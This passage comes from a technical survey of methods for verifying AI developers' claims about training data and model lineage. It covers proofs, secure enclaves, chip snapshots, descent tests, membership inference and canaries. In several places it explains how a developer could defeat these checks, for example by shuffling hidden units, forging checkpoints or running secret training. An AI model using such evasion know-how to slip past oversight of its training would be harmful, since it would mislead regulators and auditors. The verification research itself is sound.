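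However, the proof only shows how many examples carry each label. If the developer of the hypothetical chat model labelled a pathogen paper as general science, the proof would still be valid. A verifier who could read or search the dataset might find the paper, but secrecy rules this out. The verifier could ask the developer to open a random sample of examples, then check their labels against their contents. This would reveal some of the data, and although it would expose widespread mislabelling, it would probably miss a few hundred mislabelled papers among millions of examples.

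The developer can also keep the order of the data secret. In public mode, the verifier recomputes the batches from a shared seed. In private mode, the developer proves only that each example belongs to the committed dataset. Akgül and colleagues found that private mode increased proving time by just 6%, but it prevents outsiders from replaying the run. They suggest alternating between the two modes.

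### Proofs about a finished checkpoint

Liang and colleagues avoid the burden of proving how a model was trained by having the developer prove how it performs on a test instead. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot tune the weights to those texts. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed result.

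The proof covers one pass through the model, so it takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million. For the same reason, it reveals little about how the model was trained. A model could reach the same loss by learning from the declared data, from a forbidden corpus or from another company's model. Liang and colleagues call the system a proof of training, but they state that it certifies an outcome and does not show that the developer ran a particular algorithm on a particular dataset.

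The reported times are also estimates. The researchers timed individual operations on artificial inputs, interpolated some results, and added them up according to each model's dimensions. The 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights exclude any operations they did not cover. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a verifier would still need to confirm that this copy corresponds to the model the public uses.

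Such proofs could help check a training history if the developer committed to checkpoints during training. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues compares the losses of known texts at neighbouring checkpoints. A developer could prove those losses while revealing only the sampled texts and keeping the weights secret. Comparing 100 claimed texts with 100 others at two checkpoints takes 400 measurements. Liang and colleagues estimate 15.7 seconds per measurement for a model with 125 million weights, so checking one segment would take about an hour and three quarters on one GPU. Nobody appears to have tried this. The bound on skipped data would take much longer because it needs thousands of texts. A developer could also still commit to an invented checkpoint, as it could if the weights were open.

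### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner and operating system should be unable to read or change. The processor can fingerprint the program inside and sign the fingerprint with a key tied to the hardware. This process, called remote attestation, lets a distant verifier confirm which program produced a result.

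Training a large model entirely inside an enclave is impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with an image model small enough to fit, in which training took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. The paper's system, AFTUNE, lets the developer train on ordinary GPUs and uses the enclave only for later checks. It is designed for a customer who supplies the data and pays the developer to fine-tune a secret model, so it hides the weights from the verifier but not the data.

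AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. With 40 layers and 160 steps, blocks of 4 layers by 16 steps would give 100 blocks. For each block, the developer records the activations and gradients that pass between the block and neighboring layers, along with the weights and optimizer state at the block's first and last steps. The developer sends fingerprints of these records to the customer during training.

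The customer later picks some blocks, and the enclave recomputes each from its recorded inputs. A block passes if the results match its recorded outputs within a tolerance. The developer cannot invent a block without making it fit the blocks around it, because one block's outputs are its neighbours' inputs. The enclave needs to hold only a small part of the model at a time, and the customer receives only the verdict.

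The following figures are for fine-tuning on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Added training time | Records stored | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Storage would soon become a burden. At the lower rate for Qwen3-14B, a run on 200,000 examples would leave about 17 terabytes of records. Larger blocks reduce storage and slowdown, but they need a looser tolerance because rounding errors accumulate over the longer calculation.

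Sampling works as it does in replay. If a developer altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten would catch it about 65% of the time, but Jin and colleagues note that a clever developer would alter as few blocks as possible. The customer can improve the odds by choosing blocks based on the fraud it suspects. To look for poisoned data, for example, it can check the block where data enters the network at every training step. It should also wait until training has ended before checking any blocks, because a developer who sees the enclave running checks could learn which blocks the customer tends to pick.

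A developer can commit to invented states, so the existence of commitments alone does not prove that training occurred, contrary to what Jin and colleagues write.

A verifier who relies on AFTUNE has to trust the processor's manufacturer, its signing keys and the checking program. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave itself, although the suspected party owns the machine and can open it. A customer checking a cloud company may accept that risk, but a government checking a rival state may not, especially if a company in that state designed the processor. Jin and colleagues also assume that the published fingerprint of the base model is trustworthy, so AFTUNE does not check what happened before fine-tuning.

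Akgül and colleagues combined enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs. They ran the software that selects the data inside an enclave, which added 3% to 6% to the running time, and used the proofs for the numerical calculations.

### Training outside the proof

A proof covering every training step from an agreed random initialization to the released weights would rule out unrecorded updates to those weights. Existing proofs start from a base model, so they leave its pretraining unchecked, as does a replay of fine-tuning.

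Even if a proof began at the random initial weights, the chat model's developer could secretly train a second model on the pathogen texts, have it write new texts, and include those in the declared dataset, and every declared training step would still be genuine. The proof also wouldn't prevent the developer from releasing the second model elsewhere or using it privately. To rule out secret training runs, a verifier has to account for the computers that could have performed them.

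In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to verify large training runs on specialised chips without full disclosure. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which in a large run are only part of the model. The chip would have to attest that it was running the approved firmware, so that its owner could not secretly switch off the logging.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the developer's chips. For every snapshot they found, the developer would have to supply a fingerprinted transcript of the run that produced it. The two sides would check that retraining from the transcript produces the logged weights, and that no other valid transcript could produce them. A snapshot without a satisfactory transcript would point to an undeclared run. Once a transcript was verified, inspectors could check the run against rules about total computing power,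 the data, the share of reinforcement learning or the model's performance on agreed tests.

The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on how many the hidden run used. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If the hidden run used 1,000 chips, the sample would include at least one of them about 99.5% of the time. The chance would fall to 39% for a run on 100 chips and 5% for a run on 10. An inspected chip also reveals the run only if it saved a snapshot during it. If each chip saved snapshots at random times, about once a month on average, roughly 37% of the chips in a month-long run would hold no trace of it, and the chance of detecting the 1,000-chip run would fall to about 96%.

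Random inspection works only if inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit therefore wanted the countries that produce them to track every chip through the supply chain. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find or refit them. Those chips limited how small a training run the system could reliably detect. The system would also do nothing about a model that someone had already trained and copied.

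Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems, and researchers have made the most progress on the transcripts. Choi and colleagues developed their memorization tests to check transcripts, and exact replay has since removed much of the hardware noise that made this difficult. AFTUNE uses attested enclaves because they are widely available on ordinary processors, but Jin and colleagues describe support for them on training accelerators as inconsistent. To reveal undeclared runs, the plan needs training chips that log weight snapshots and an international register that accounts for all such chips, but there is no public sign of either.

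### Access to training records in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal access, and has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, including descriptions of where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and how much computing power the training used. It can also request any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine developers that do not comply.

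These powers clearly cover written descriptions of training. They may also cover logs and checkpoints, if the Commission can show that it needs them to assess compliance. But the Act does not require developers to publish commitments during training or to save the full states needed for replay. The Commission could therefore obtain a record and have no good way to test whether it is true.

Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, so its law does not yet give any verifier access to training records. Whether the audits provide that access will depend on how far auditors may look beyond a company's policies and reports. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for filtering pathogen texts without checking any of the training data.

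In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These voluntary promises give outsiders no enforceable right to training records, and each company can decide which systems the evaluators may see. But an evaluator present during a training run could collect fingerprints of the data and checkpoints as the developer produces them, which a regulator who arrives after the run cannot do.

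## Tests of descent between models

A verifier who has only a finished model can still test whether it descends from another model whose history is better known. Statistical evidence is stronger for this than for any other forensic question, because the verifier can calculate how often unrelated models would produce the same evidence by chance.

If the hypothetical chat model descends from a base model whose developer openly trained on the pathogen texts, the claim to have excluded them is false. If it descends from a base model with a verified and filtered dataset, the verifier knows the source of most of its training but still knows nothing about the later fine-tuning.

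### Shuffled hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. The method uses the fact that reordering a layer's hidden units does not change what the network computes. Fine-tuning keeps the units in the same order, so unit 7 of a fine-tuned model is usually a slightly altered version of unit 7 of its base model. There is no special relationship between the two unit 7s if the models started from separate random weights.

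The verifier first calculates some measure of similarity $\phi$ between the weights of models A and B. It then makes $T$ copies of A, each with its hidden units in a random order, and calculates the similarity $\phi_t$ of each copy to B. Leaving aside the treatment of ties, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi_t \ge \phi\}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when the original resembles B more closely than any copy does. For unrelated models, this happens 1% of the time.

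The p-value is exact if model A's random starting weights come from a distribution that treats all hidden units alike and its training rule also treats them alike. Training was then just as likely to produce any copy of A with its hidden units shuffled as to produce A itself, so the verifier can generate equally likely models without training any. Ordinary random starts and common optimizers such as Adam meet these conditions, but a rule that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. The result holds for any training data and requires no assumptions about B, so a dishonest supplier of B cannot cause a false positive.

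Shuffling takes too long when the verifier wants very small p-values, since a p-value of one in a billion would need about a billion copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. An algorithm pairs every unit in A with a unit in B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position. The verifier measures this with Spearman's rank correlation,

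$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of unit $i$ and its partner. If the five units of a small layer pair with units 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. For unrelated models every pairing is equally likely, so the distribution of $\rho$ is known and the verifier can convert it straight into a p-value. Separate layers give independent p-values, which the verifier can combine into one.

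### Results on known relatives

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. The models form 210 pairs, and public documentation shows that 69 of those pairs are related. The tests found all 69. For the other 141 pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for unrelated models. The following comparisons are all with Llama 2-7B. The last column gives the logarithm of the difference between the two models' predictions, so a lower number means more similar predictions.

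| Model | True relation to Llama 2-7B | p-value from weights | Difference in predictions (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (first version) | Independent | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Derived | Below $10^{-307}$ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama-7B | Derived | Below $10^{-307}$ | −10.62 |
| Llemma-7B | Derived | Below $10^{-307}$ | −10.24 |

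The first Llama predicts text more like Llama 2 than any of the three models derived from Llama 2 does, although Meta trained it separately. Comparing outputs would therefore have wrongly identified the first Llama as the model most closely related to Llama 2.

Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through Code Llama, is the hardest case in the table. Its link to Llama 2 was still unmistakable, even though training Code Llama and then Llemma added a total of 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

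The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B. Two other models with the same architecture gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2, but the test shows only that the two are not independent. It would give the same result if Llama 2 derived from Miqu or if both came from a third model. Determining the direction requires outside evidence, such as release dates.

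A p-value of $10^{-307}$ also isn't the probability of a mistake. It rules out coincidence, but the chance that someone uploaded the wrong file under a model's name is far higher than one in $10^{307}$.

Shared training data does not cause false positives. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset with the same recipe, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four checkpoints, the p-values from all their tests ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which uses a different fingerprint, also kept the data order the same, and models from different random seeds still had distinct fingerprints.

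The same property means that the test does not detect some kinds of influence. If a developer starts from new random weights and trains a model on another model's outputs (distillation), Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. A high p-value for the chat model would therefore not rule out that the developer had trained it on texts written by a model trained on the pathogen literature.

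### Matching activations

A supplier can defeat the first test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes seconds and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four well-known models reduced the ordinary similarity between their weights and those of the base models by more than 93%. The first test also requires both models to have the same architecture, so it cannot compare a model with a smaller version cut from it.

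Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for these cases that relies on the gated layers in most current language models. Each hidden unit in such a layer calculates a "gate" value and an "up" value from its input, passes the gate value through a simple function, and multiplies the result by the up value. A supplier who moves a unit has to move the weights for both values together, or the layer would multiply the wrong numbers.

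The verifier feeds the same text to both models and records the gate and up values of every unit. It then pairs the units of A with those of B twice, first using only the gate values, then only the up values. If B is a shuffled copy of A, both pairings recover the same shuffle. For example, if the supplier moved units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2, both pairings would match them with units 3, 1 and 2 of B. For unrelated models, the two pairings should be independent. The verifier measures their agreement with the same rank correlation as before.

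This test does not give an exact p-value. In the first test, shuffling guarantees the distribution of results for unrelated models, but nobody has proved that the two pairings in this test must disagree for such models. Two unrelated models might each learn a unit that responds to dates, for instance, and both of the unit's values might then match. Zhu and colleagues checked the test on the 141 independent pairs and found results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. This supports using ordinary thresholds such as 1% or 5%, but 141 pairs are too few to show that a result of $10^{-60}$ is really that improbable for unrelated models.

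To simulate a determined supplier, Zhu and colleagues replaced one of Vicuna-7B v1.5's 32 gated layers at a time with a layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still connected every replacement to the matching layer of Llama 2. The weakest result, about $10^{-26}$, was for a layer whose replacement imitated the original poorly. They did not replace all 32 layers at once, which a supplier with more computing power might try.

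For older models such as GPT-2, which have no gated layers, the verifier trains a gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model and then compares the two imitations. The result was $3 \times 10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

The second test can also trace individual parts of a model. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks in the larger model with each of the 28 in the smaller one and counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. Chance would produce about 0.09 such matches among the 896 comparisons. The matches showed which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within the first block, Meta seems to have kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, drawn from all parts of the layer.

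Weight comparisons reveal partial copying in a similar way. StripedHyena-Nous-7B contains some layers from Mistral-7B and some new ones. Zhu and colleagues tested parts of the first block separately and found a p-value of about $10^{-189}$ for the attention query weights, but 0.52 and 0.72 for two of the three matrices in the gated layer. A single score for the whole model would not have shown this difference.

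Developers can also build a larger model from a smaller one. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. The paper's method detected the shared origin, but a common method of comparing the internal activity of two networks did not.

### Traces of training order

A supplier may offer access to a model only through an interface, so that its weights can't be compared with another model's. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test for this case that uses the ancestor's training order. Like the memorization tests on checkpoints, it relies on language models memorizing recent data better than older data. A model derived from the ancestor should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in the ancestor's training.

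Let $x_i$ be a text from the ancestor's training data, $t_i$ its position in the training order, and $\mu(x_i)$ the probability that the suspected derivative gives to it. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\phi = \rho\left(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

If the ancestor's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can favour the later texts only by chance. The verifier can therefore calculate an exact p-value, whatever the data contains. Zhu and colleagues make the same kind of argument about hidden units, but there the randomness comes from the starting weights instead of the data order.

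Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. The verifier can remove much of this noise by dividing each probability by the probability an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text. This reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A small correlation $\rho$ over $n$ texts is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts is therefore one standard error from zero, and chance would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. Over a million texts, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

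Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results predicted text much worse than their base models, so fine-tuning had hidden their descent only by badly damaging them.

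Traces of the training order can last through much further training. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test using the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$. For a later OLMo model with 2.3 trillion more tokens, the p-value was below $10^{-4}$, but only after 256 million tokens of queries. The test also works if the interface returns text without probabilities, because the verifier can estimate them from the model's answers.

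The same method revealed an apparent error in a public training record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's predictions instead followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. Researchers had commonly used this model to study training, apparently without noticing the discrepancy. If a developer discloses its data order, others can therefore check its documentation against the finished model.

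### Working from text alone

Sometimes a verifier has only text, such as posts from a suspected automated account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this harder case.

The first test looks for eight-token phrases that the text shares with each batch of the ancestor's training data. If the text came from the ancestor or a derivative, it should share more phrases with later batches. The test requires no retraining, but Kuditipudi and colleagues say it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. That seems optimistic given their own results. For text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and no fine-tuning, the median p-value was 0.3 at 640,000 tokens and fell below 0.01 only at 6.4 million.

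The second approach repeats the last part of the ancestor's training several times, with the same data in a new random order each time. The verifier then calculates how much better the original model predicts the suspicious text than the retrained models do:

$$z = \frac{\chi_0 - \bar{\chi}}{s}$$

Here $\chi_0$ is the log-probability of the text under the original model, and $\bar{\chi}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its log-probability under the retrained models. The models differ only in the order of their final training data, so a text that is clearly more probable under the original than under the others probably came from the original or a model derived from it.

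A few hundred tokens can be enough for this version of the test. In experiments with very small models, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06, partly because there were only two retrained models for comparison. The p-values are also approximate, because they assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Fine-tuning is a more serious problem, because in the small models the test stopped working once the number of fine-tuning documents reached 1% of the number used in the original training.

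### Help from the ancestor's developer

All of these tests need a candidate ancestor, and some need much more. They can work without help from the supplier of the suspicious model, but only if someone else provides the missing information.

| Test | Needed from the suspected derivative | Needed from the ancestor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled hidden units | Weights, same architecture | Weights | Exact |
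| Activation matching | Weights | Weights | Approximate |
| Training order, with queries | Answers to chosen texts | Ordered training data | Exact |
| Training order, shared phrases | Millions of tokens of text | Ordered training data | Exact |
| Training order, with retraining | Hundreds of tokens of text | Ordered training data, a late checkpoint and the training setup | Approximate |

Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight ancestor, so the first two tests often need no cooperation. The training order is usually secret, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about copyright or competitors could disclose it for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

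This arrangement makes the verifier depend on the ancestor's developer, who may have reasons to lie. A developer that wanted to accuse a rival of copying its model could measure the rival model's probability for each of 100,000 texts, sort the texts from least to most probable, and present the result as its own model's training order. The correlation would be perfect. The p-value is exact only if the order was random and fixed before anyone could compare it with the suspected model. Publishing a commitment to the data order during training would prevent this fraud, as would calculating the order from the data's fingerprints.

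An accuser could also take the rival's model, fine-tune it slightly and claim that the result was the original. The test of Zhu and colleagues would correctly detect that the two models were related, but it would not show who copied whom. A fingerprint of the rival's weights with an early enough date would expose the accuser. Forensic tests therefore work best when at least one of the two developers kept the kind of records that cooperative verification requires.

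### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Outside these carefully designed tests, people often judge descent from a similarity score. A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 showed how this can go wrong. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, published an analysis reporting 96.8% similarity between parts of Upstage's model Solar Open 100B and parts of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* explains that descent from GLM would have broken the rules of a government-backed project that required companies to train their models from scratch.

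Ko compared the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the values passing between layers, using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. These parameters can all be positive and close to the same value, so that any two lists of them point in nearly the same direction. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though their ups and downs do not match. Their correlation, which first subtracts the average from each list, is −0.5. A shuffling test would have revealed the problem, because all six orders of the second list give a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

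Upstage responded the next day. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion and showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, while about 2,000 people watched online. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reports that the dispute soon ended with a public apology and technical verification.

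An online analysis, *solar vs glm*, concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another. It reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model derived from it, and about 0.02 between GLM and an independent model, so a better choice of measure would have helped. Upstage's records also mattered, because they let the company show logs and checkpoints within a day, though showing them proves less than replaying them would.

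Other similarity scores have error rates that are easy to overlook. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tested its fingerprint on 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, it recognised 27 related pairs and wrongly linked four unrelated ones. The threshold came from experience with these models, so a verifier can't know in advance how often it would fail on a new architecture, whereas an exact test lets the verifier choose the false positive rate beforehand.

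Scores based on outputs can also be high for models that share training data but not descent. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models favour when they respond to 250 fixed prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while fine-tuned versions of the same base model scored only 0.39. A verifier who relied on this score alone might accuse a developer of copying a model when the developer had only used the same public dataset.

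### Family trees

Regulators and companies that host models may want to know how thousands of models are related. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone, but that covering a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and that perhaps thousands of new models are added each day.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 2,000 models form about 2 million pairs. If nearly all of them were unrelated, a fingerprint with a 4.4% false positive rate would produce about 88,000 false links, while an exact test with a p-value threshold of one in a billion would be expected to produce 0.002. Very small p-values, which seem excessive for a single pair, are therefore useful in a large search.

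A verifier could save time by using a rough fingerprint to make a shortlist and an exact test to check it. *TokenPrint* is more promising for making the shortlist. It ranked candidate base models for five "R1 distillations", existing models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its R1 model, and placed the correct base first once and second four times. A search like this can miss unpublished ancestors, such as a developer's internal models, and the exact test cannot find an ancestor that is missing from the shortlist.

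Even a complete set of links between models would not show which models descended from which. Zhu and colleagues cannot tell a parent and child from two siblings, and they leave this to future work. Release dates help, although a company may publish a derived model before its ancestor. Some models also have several parents, because people create them by averaging the weights of existing models. Kuditipudi and colleagues included such averages among their derivatives, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that existing methods mostly assume a single parent and cannot accurately measure how much each parent contributed. A verifier might therefore establish that the chat model is related to a base model trained on a filtered dataset without knowing how much of the chat model came from elsewhere.

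## Training data inferred from finished weights

Tests of descent can link a finished model to a known ancestor, but they reveal nothing about the data that later developers added. A verifier may want to know whether a particular document was in the training data, or what kinds of data the developer used. Both are harder to establish than descent, mainly because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without the data.

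### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Membership inference tests whether a candidate item, such as a paper about a pathogen, was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the item and reports a match if the loss is below a cutoff. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so newer methods estimate how likely the observed loss would be with and without training on the item, and use the ratio of the two.

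Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat this as a hypothesis test. They imagine a developer that has collected an item $x$ and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right]$$

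where $D_0$ is the dataset without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on it, $T(f,x)$ is the measured quantity, such as the loss, and $S$ is the range of values that counts as a match. To estimate this rate, a researcher would train many models on $D_0$ and count the matches. If 3 out of 300 such models gave a match, the rate would be about 1%.

Researchers can measure how often a membership inference test gives false positives by training small models of their own without the data in question. Outsiders usually can't do this for a production model because they know neither its dataset nor its exact training procedure. Even if they knew both, they would have to retrain the model many times. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that membership inference cannot prove that a production model was trained on a particular piece of ordinary data. Better methods would not change this, because their users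 still could not show how often the results would wrongly implicate a developer.

The objection is weaker when the developer cooperates. In the memorization tests on checkpoints, the previous checkpoint is a model that has not yet trained on the segment's data, at least during the first pass. The developer could also rerun part of the training without the item. A verifier with only the finished weights has neither the earlier checkpoint nor the rerun, and a developer accused on this evidence could respond with a forged record that leaves the item out.

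### Comparison texts from after the cutoff

Researchers often replace the missing comparison models with comparison texts. They run the test on texts published after the model's training data was collected, which the model cannot have trained on. If the test reports a match for 1% of these texts, they take 1% as its false positive rate.

This estimates how often the test flags unseen texts on one model. The true false positive rate is how often the test would flag one text across the many models that could have been trained without it. In a hypothetical example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that reports a match when the loss is below 0.5 would wrongly report one for $x$ half the time, but the comparison texts would give an estimated rate of zero.

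A more practical problem is that later texts differ from earlier ones. A news article from 2016 mentions different people and events from one written in 2023. A model trained on other 2016 articles would probably predict the 2016 article better, even if it had never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies which found that this difference makes the training and non-training texts in common benchmarks easy to tell apart. Current membership tests became largely ineffective once researchers removed the difference.

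One response is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues tried this with scientific preprints and OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data ends in February 2023. Simple classifiers could not tell preprints posted in the month before the cutoff from those posted in the month after. But the cutoff is only the date of the newest data in the collection. If the developer had downloaded the preprints a year before the cutoff, the training data would have included none of the preprints that the test assumed were in it.

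The method also works only for texts from around the cutoff, which a model is less likely to have memorized because they have had little time to spread across the web. Published cutoffs can be unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI has acknowledged its datasets may include material from after the official date.

### Near neighbours of the training data

A test can have a low false positive rate on a large and suitable set of comparison items and still make many errors on the items that matter most. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested image models with unseen pictures that closely resembled training pictures. They found these lookalikes in other public datasets, generated them, or made them by slightly altering unseen pictures. False positive rates on the lookalikes were up to several thousand times the rate for the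 dataset as a whole. A test that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unseen pictures overall could wrongly flag a large share of the lookalikes.

Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor presents pictures that a membership test has flagged. The accused developer could respond with any number of similar pictures that it certainly never used, and show that the test flags those too. They compare this with studies of firearm matching, in which examiners wrongly matched ammunition to a gun 0.02% of the time when the right gun was always among the options, but 1.5% of the time in a study without that guarantee.

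They conclude that membership tests are better at identifying a group of similar items that the model has memorized than at identifying the exact item. If this also holds for language models, a match on a pathogen paper would suggest that the chat model's developer had used closely related material. This may be more useful to a safety verifier than to a copyright owner, who has to show that the developer used a particular text. But the related material could be a permitted textbook, so the match would not show that the developer had broken its promise to exclude the corpus.

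### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tries to get stronger evidence by testing many texts together. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by a tenth of the standard deviation across texts, which is far too little to detect in a single text. With 1,000 suspected texts and 1,000 comparison texts, the difference between the two averages would be about 2.2 standard errors. With 10,000 of each, it would be about 7.1, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

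Maini and colleagues proposed using unreleased drafts as the comparison texts for such tests. A newspaper, for example, could compare the model's loss on its published articles with the loss on earlier drafts. The drafts have the same authors, subjects and dates as the articles, so they avoid most of the problems with later texts. If the loss is consistently lower on the published versions, the developer probably trained on them.

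Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished and complete than a draft, so it may be easier for a model to predict even if the model never trained on it. Testing more articles does not help, because a small difference in writing quality becomes statistically significant just as easily as real memorization.

They also argue that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data, the model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it had trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To measure the false positive rate correctly, someone would have to replace the name across the web, change everything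 else the books had influenced, and retrain the model.

The objection matters much less for obscure material than for Harry Potter, which is an extreme case. A laboratory with 2,000 interchangeable measurement records could publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest secret. The two halves would differ only by chance, and few people would quote individual records. Zhang and colleagues accept that this kind of comparison can be sound with suitably chosen data. Its main weakness is that the data's owner has to prepare it before the developer collects the data, and most owners have not done so.

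### Random canaries

A canary is a random string that someone adds to a text so they can later test whether a model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. The verifier measures the model's loss on every number the publisher could have chosen, ranks the numbers from lowest to highest loss, and finds the real number's rank.

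Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible canaries, and let the verifier report a match if the real canary is among the $k$ with the lowest loss. If the publisher chose it uniformly at random and the choice had no influence on the model, then

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For any model, at most $k$ canaries can be in the first $k$ places, so a randomly chosen canary is one of them with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. The verifier does not need to know how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data.

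There are a billion nine-digit numbers if leading zeros are allowed. The probability that the real one has the lowest loss by chance is at most one in a billion, and the probability that it is among the 10 million with the lowest losses is at most 1%. Measuring a billion losses would take a lot of computation, but the verifier can compare the real number with a random sample of alternatives. If the test requires the real number to have a lower loss than 999 sampled alternatives, its false positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

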